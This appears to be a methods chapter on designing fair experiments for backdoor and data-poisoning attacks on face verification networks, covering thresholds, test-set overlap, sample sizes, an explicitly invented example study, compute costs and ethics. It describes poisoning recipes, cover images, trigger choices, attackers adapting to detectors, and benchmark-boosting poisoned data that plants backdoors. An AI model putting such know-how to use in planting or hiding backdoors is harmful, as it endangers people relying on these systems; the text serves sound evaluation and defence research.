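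Separate collections often contain the same people, especially celebrities. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, found that overlap between the LFW test pictures and a common training collection, MS1MV2, makes networks look more accurate than they are. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, show that this overestimate grows as the FMR gets stricter. Removing only the overlapping people from the test, while keeping the same network, multiplied the false non-match rate (FNMR) by 3.6 at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and by 13.9 at 1 in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect.

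The cause is the threshold. Training teaches the model to separate the people in the training data, so they rarely produce the high impostor scores that determine a strict threshold. If the test includes many of these people, the threshold will be too low. In a backdoor study, this would also make the attack look more successful.

Dai and colleagues search for overlapping people in four steps:

1. Choose a face network whose training did not use the collection under examination.
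2. Compare each test person with everyone in the training collection and note the highest similarity.
3. Repeat the search for people from the training collection with their own entry hidden, to learn how high the best match gets when the person is absent.
4. Flag the test people whose best match exceeds 99.9% of those scores.

An overlap check flagged 14.3% of the people in IJB-C, a standard test collection, as present in the training collection WebFace42M. The makers of WebFace42M had already tried to remove IJB-C's people, using a fixed similarity threshold of 0.7. A manual check of 100 flagged people suggested that about 9.9% of IJB-C's people were in the training data.

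### Set the threshold first, and reset it for each network

The tester has to set the threshold on clean pictures at a stated FMR, before seeing any attack scores. Some papers choose it differently. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025), for example, uses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on nine tenths of the test pairs, so a reader can't tell how many strangers the system would accept.

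Poisoning can also shift the scores of pictures without the trigger, so each poisoned network needs its own threshold. Suppose the unpoisoned network has an FMR of 1 in 10,000 at a threshold of 0.40, but poisoning has raised the similarity scores between different people, so the poisoned network needs a threshold of 0.46 to keep the same FMR. Five pictures of Ben with the trigger score 0.42, 0.44, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.50 against Ana's template. All five pass at the old threshold, but only two pass at the new one.

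The lower rate, 40%, is the better measure for a bank that tests the network before using it. Some buyers don't test, and instead keep the old threshold when they install an update or use the threshold that the supplier recommends. For these buyers, a paper can also report the attack success rate (ASR) at the unpoisoned network's threshold and the poisoned network's FMR at that same threshold. Testers must use only ordinary pictures to reset the threshold, because including attack trials would raise it in response to the attack, which a real operator could not do.

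### Draw the pairs at random

The original papers on feature collision and convex polytope each relied mostly on one pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that attack success changed greatly when they drew the pairs at random. They also fixed the random seed so that every attack was tested on the same draws.

The same approach works for choosing impostors and targets. Some people in Unnervik's tests were much easier to impersonate than others, so a hand-picked pair can make a recipe look excellent or useless. New pairs should also use new people where possible, to keep the results independent.

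Attackers may choose a target who already resembles them, and the experiment should report this case separately. For example, the best verification results in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* come from unusually similar pairs of speakers. These results apply to an attacker who can pick among many customers, but not to one who wants a particular customer's account. Testers can select similar pairs using an unpoisoned network that is not used elsewhere in the study. Some of these impostors will pass without any poisoning, so this group needs its own benign baseline.

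### Equal poison, equal triggers, equal training

A paper should report the number of altered pictures and their share of the pictures under the target's name, as well as the poisoning rate, because two attacks can't be compared fairly on the rate alone. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% but changed the size of the training collection, the feature collision and convex polytope attacks switched rank. The number of altered pictures should include cover images, which teach the network to ignore the trigger on other people.

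A fair experiment would also fix the trigger size, because larger patches worked much better in tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues. Their benchmark limits every backdoor attack to a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. For faces, the trigger's position also matters.

Every method should train for the same number of passes through the data, with a learning rate schedule that fits the length of the run. The faulty schedules in BackdoorBench show that equal passes alone don't make training equal. Öztürk and colleagues gave every method 40 passes but used different learning rates for some of them, which is reasonable because a single setting can favour one method. Abad and colleagues recommend using default settings for every method or putting the same effort into tuning each one. If one attack gets ten trial runs for tuning, the others should get ten as well, on pairs that don't appear in the final test.

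### Photograph everyone again

A network can memorise a particular picture. The feature collision attack tries to get one target picture misclassified, and when Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped that picture, the attack succeeded only 7% of the time.

Splitting a person's pictures at random doesn't solve this, because two frames from one video may land on opposite sides of the split. Öztürk and colleagues treated nearly identical pictures as a single "capture instance" and kept only one, then set aside 20% of the remaining pictures of each person they wanted the network to forget. For a backdoor study, the best test pictures are taken on another day with another camera, while the impostor wears the real trigger. Le Roux and colleagues' sticky note worked much less often across days than within one day.

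### What a test of defences needs in addition

A defence may damage even a network with no backdoor. Xu and colleagues therefore train a clean network to match each poisoned one, using the same settings and random seed but ordinary pictures in place of the poisoned ones, and apply the defence to both. In one test, fine-tuning lowered the poisoned network's accuracy by 2.10 percentage points but the clean network's by only 0.13. Another defence, I-BAU, lowered the clean network's accuracy by 5.70 points. For verification, the FNMR at a fixed FMR can replace accuracy.

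Each defender must also receive the same amount of clean data. Fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network and retrains the rest, lowered the performance of unpoisoned twins by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it.

Testers should include weak backdoors as well as strong ones, because a backdoor that works half the time is still useful to an attacker who can try several times. Unnervik and colleagues did not include weak backdoors when they tested model pairing.

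Of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. This attacker should get the finished defence before designing the attack. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026), a study on hiding gender and ethnicity in face templates, illustrates why the order matters. A method can completely defeat the classifier used in its training, but a new classifier trained afterwards can still recover the hidden information.

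A fair comparison also needs detectors to have the same false-alarm rate. If one detector catches 90% of attacks with 5% false alarms and another catches 80% with 1%, the figures don't show which is better. The tester can set both detectors to a 1% false-alarm rate on the people used to set thresholds, then measure the detection rate and the actual false-alarm rate on the test people.

### How many people and networks?

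If a failure has probability p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30,000 comparisons without a false match, the limit p is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. For 20 trained networks without a failed attack, p is 14%, so the recipe could still fail about one time in seven. Lowering p to 5% would take 59 networks without a failure.

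Thirty thousand comparisons can confirm a threshold, but they are too few to choose one. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, they would contain about three false matches, and the threshold would depend on the three highest scores. Dai and colleagues cite two rules of thumb, which require at least 10 or at least 30 expected false matches. Ten leave an uncertainty of about ±62% in the FMR, and by the same calculation, 30 leave about ±36%. The table gives the smallest number of people who can form enough pairs:

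| FMR | People for 10 false matches | People for 30 false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 448 | 776 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,415 | 2,450 |
| 1 in a million | 4,473 | 7,747 |

Small test groups fall well short of this. In one experiment, George and colleagues tested on 80 people, who form only 3,160 pairs. Even with no false matches, that is too few pairs to show that the FMR is much below 1 in 1,000.

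The table counts every pair of people as independent, which is optimistic because different pairs can include the same person. The 3,531 people in IJB-C form 6.2 million pairs, but Fogliato and colleagues' minimum is 1,765 independent comparisons. At an FMR of 1 in a million, Dai and colleagues measured an effective number of 2.7 million independent comparisons, much closer to the number of pairs. Sharing people usually matters more at higher error rates, so a tester working at an FMR of 1 in 10,000 should estimate the effective number instead of copying this result.

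Comparing two attacks takes more networks than most papers train. Suppose one attack has a true success rate of 80% and another 60%. With 20 networks each, the most likely result is 16 successes against 12, but two equally good attacks would differ by that much about 30% of the time. Researchers would need roughly 80 networks per attack for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Using the same pairs and random seeds for both attacks can reduce this number, because the comparison then depends only on the pairs where one attack succeeds and the other fails.

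Defences also need to be tested over repeated runs. When Abad and colleagues ran the same test ten times, the attack success rate varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. To avoid selecting favourable results, researchers can publish their planned runs and predictions in advance. Xu and colleagues did so for their main experiment and reported the predictions that failed.

### A filled-in report for an invented study

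The numbers in this example are invented. A research group wants to know whether cover images improve a one-to-one attack on a face network. Attack A uses 100 poisoned pictures of the impostor in glasses, labelled with the target's name. Attack B uses 50 of these and 50 cover images, which show other people in the same glasses, labelled with their own names.

Each network trains on a million pictures of 20,000 people. The group uses another 2,000 people to set thresholds and 2,000 more for testing. It draws 40 random pairs from the test people, with nobody in more than one pair. For each pair, it trains one network with attack A, one with attack B and one without poison. The attacker supplies pictures and labels but doesn't control the training. Each impostor makes ten attempts in real glasses, at least a week after the training pictures were taken and in front of a different camera.

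| Invented result | Attack A | Attack B | Unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained, random pairs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Networks left out of the results | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FMR on test people (goal: 0.010%) | 0.011% | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| FNMR on test people | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Impostor with glasses passes as target (ASR per attempt) | 71% | 54% | 0.4% |
| Networks with an ASR of at least 50% | 30 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
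| 95% interval for that share | 60% to 86% | 40% to 69% | 0% to 9% |
| Impostor without glasses passes as target | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Other people with glasses pass as target | 38% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Impostor with glasses passes as other people | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similar-looking pairs with an ASR of at least 50% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Attacks missed by a detector with 1% false alarms, strong backdoors | 20% | 22% | – |
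| The same, weak backdoors (ASR below 50%) | 60% | 65% | – |
| ASR with the detector in use | 15% | 13% | – |
| The same, attacker knows the detector (20 networks per attack) | 41% | 33% | – |
| FNMR with the detector in use | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.1% |

Attack A has the higher ASR, but 38% of attempts by other people in the glasses also succeed, so it is only partly a one-to-one attack. Attack B is more exclusive but less reliable. The intervals for the two attacks overlap, and if the networks had used unrelated pairs, chance would produce a difference this large about 10% of the time. Because both attacks used the same pairs, the group can look at the 12 pairs on which they disagreed. A alone worked on ten of these and B alone on two. If the attacks were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time.

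The detector appears to work well until the attacker adapts to it. It raises the false non-match rate (FNMR) by about one percentage point on both poisoned and unpoisoned networks, so it would reject honest users more often even without an attack.

### What such a study would cost

The hypothetical study needs 190 networks: 120 for the random pairs, 30 for the ten similar pairs and 40 for the attacker who knows the detector. At ten hours per network, one machine would take 79 days. Abad and colleagues' comparison took more than 170 days of computing for 2,798 successful runs, although their networks were image classifiers and two of their datasets contained only small images.

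Some designs need less computation but change what the experiment measures. Researchers could plant many backdoors in one network, each with its own trigger, but each may then work less often, as in the multi-target voice study. They could also fine-tune copies of one clean network, as Le Roux and colleagues did for their main extractor attacks. Those results would apply to a company that fine-tunes on poisoned data, but would be less informative about one that trains from scratch. It may be better to save computation by testing fewer attacks, with enough networks for each.

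Face data raises legal and ethical problems. Developers commonly train on pictures of celebrities collected from the web, and the celebrities have not agreed to be targets in an attack experiment. European data protection law gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people. It also protects data on ethnic origin, which others can infer from stored face templates, as *TEMPER* points out. A licence to use a collection for research may not cover publishing altered pictures or networks trained on them.

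Volunteers can agree to act as impostors and targets. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* used its three authors' own faces for the attack. Volunteers should know that withdrawal has limits. Öztürk and colleagues explain that a face network can still recognise someone after their pictures are deleted and it is retrained, because it also recognises people it was never trained on. Copies of a poisoned network that others have already downloaded would also keep the backdoor.

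Openness and safety conflict most directly when researchers release their networks. BackdoorBench offers all its evaluated networks for download, which lets others check the results. Its networks classify images, but if researchers released a poisoned face network this way, somebody could build it into a real product, by mistake or on purpose. Poisoned data can spread in the same way. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training data that both raises a model's benchmark score and plants a backdoor, so developers have a reason to adopt it. The backdoors worked in 82% to 100% of trials on new test data.

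A reasonable compromise is to publish the code, the settings, the lists of pairs where consent allows, and the scores of every trial. Other researchers could then recalculate the error rates at any threshold without the networks. Those who need the poisoned networks to test a defence could request them, and the file names should include a clear warning.
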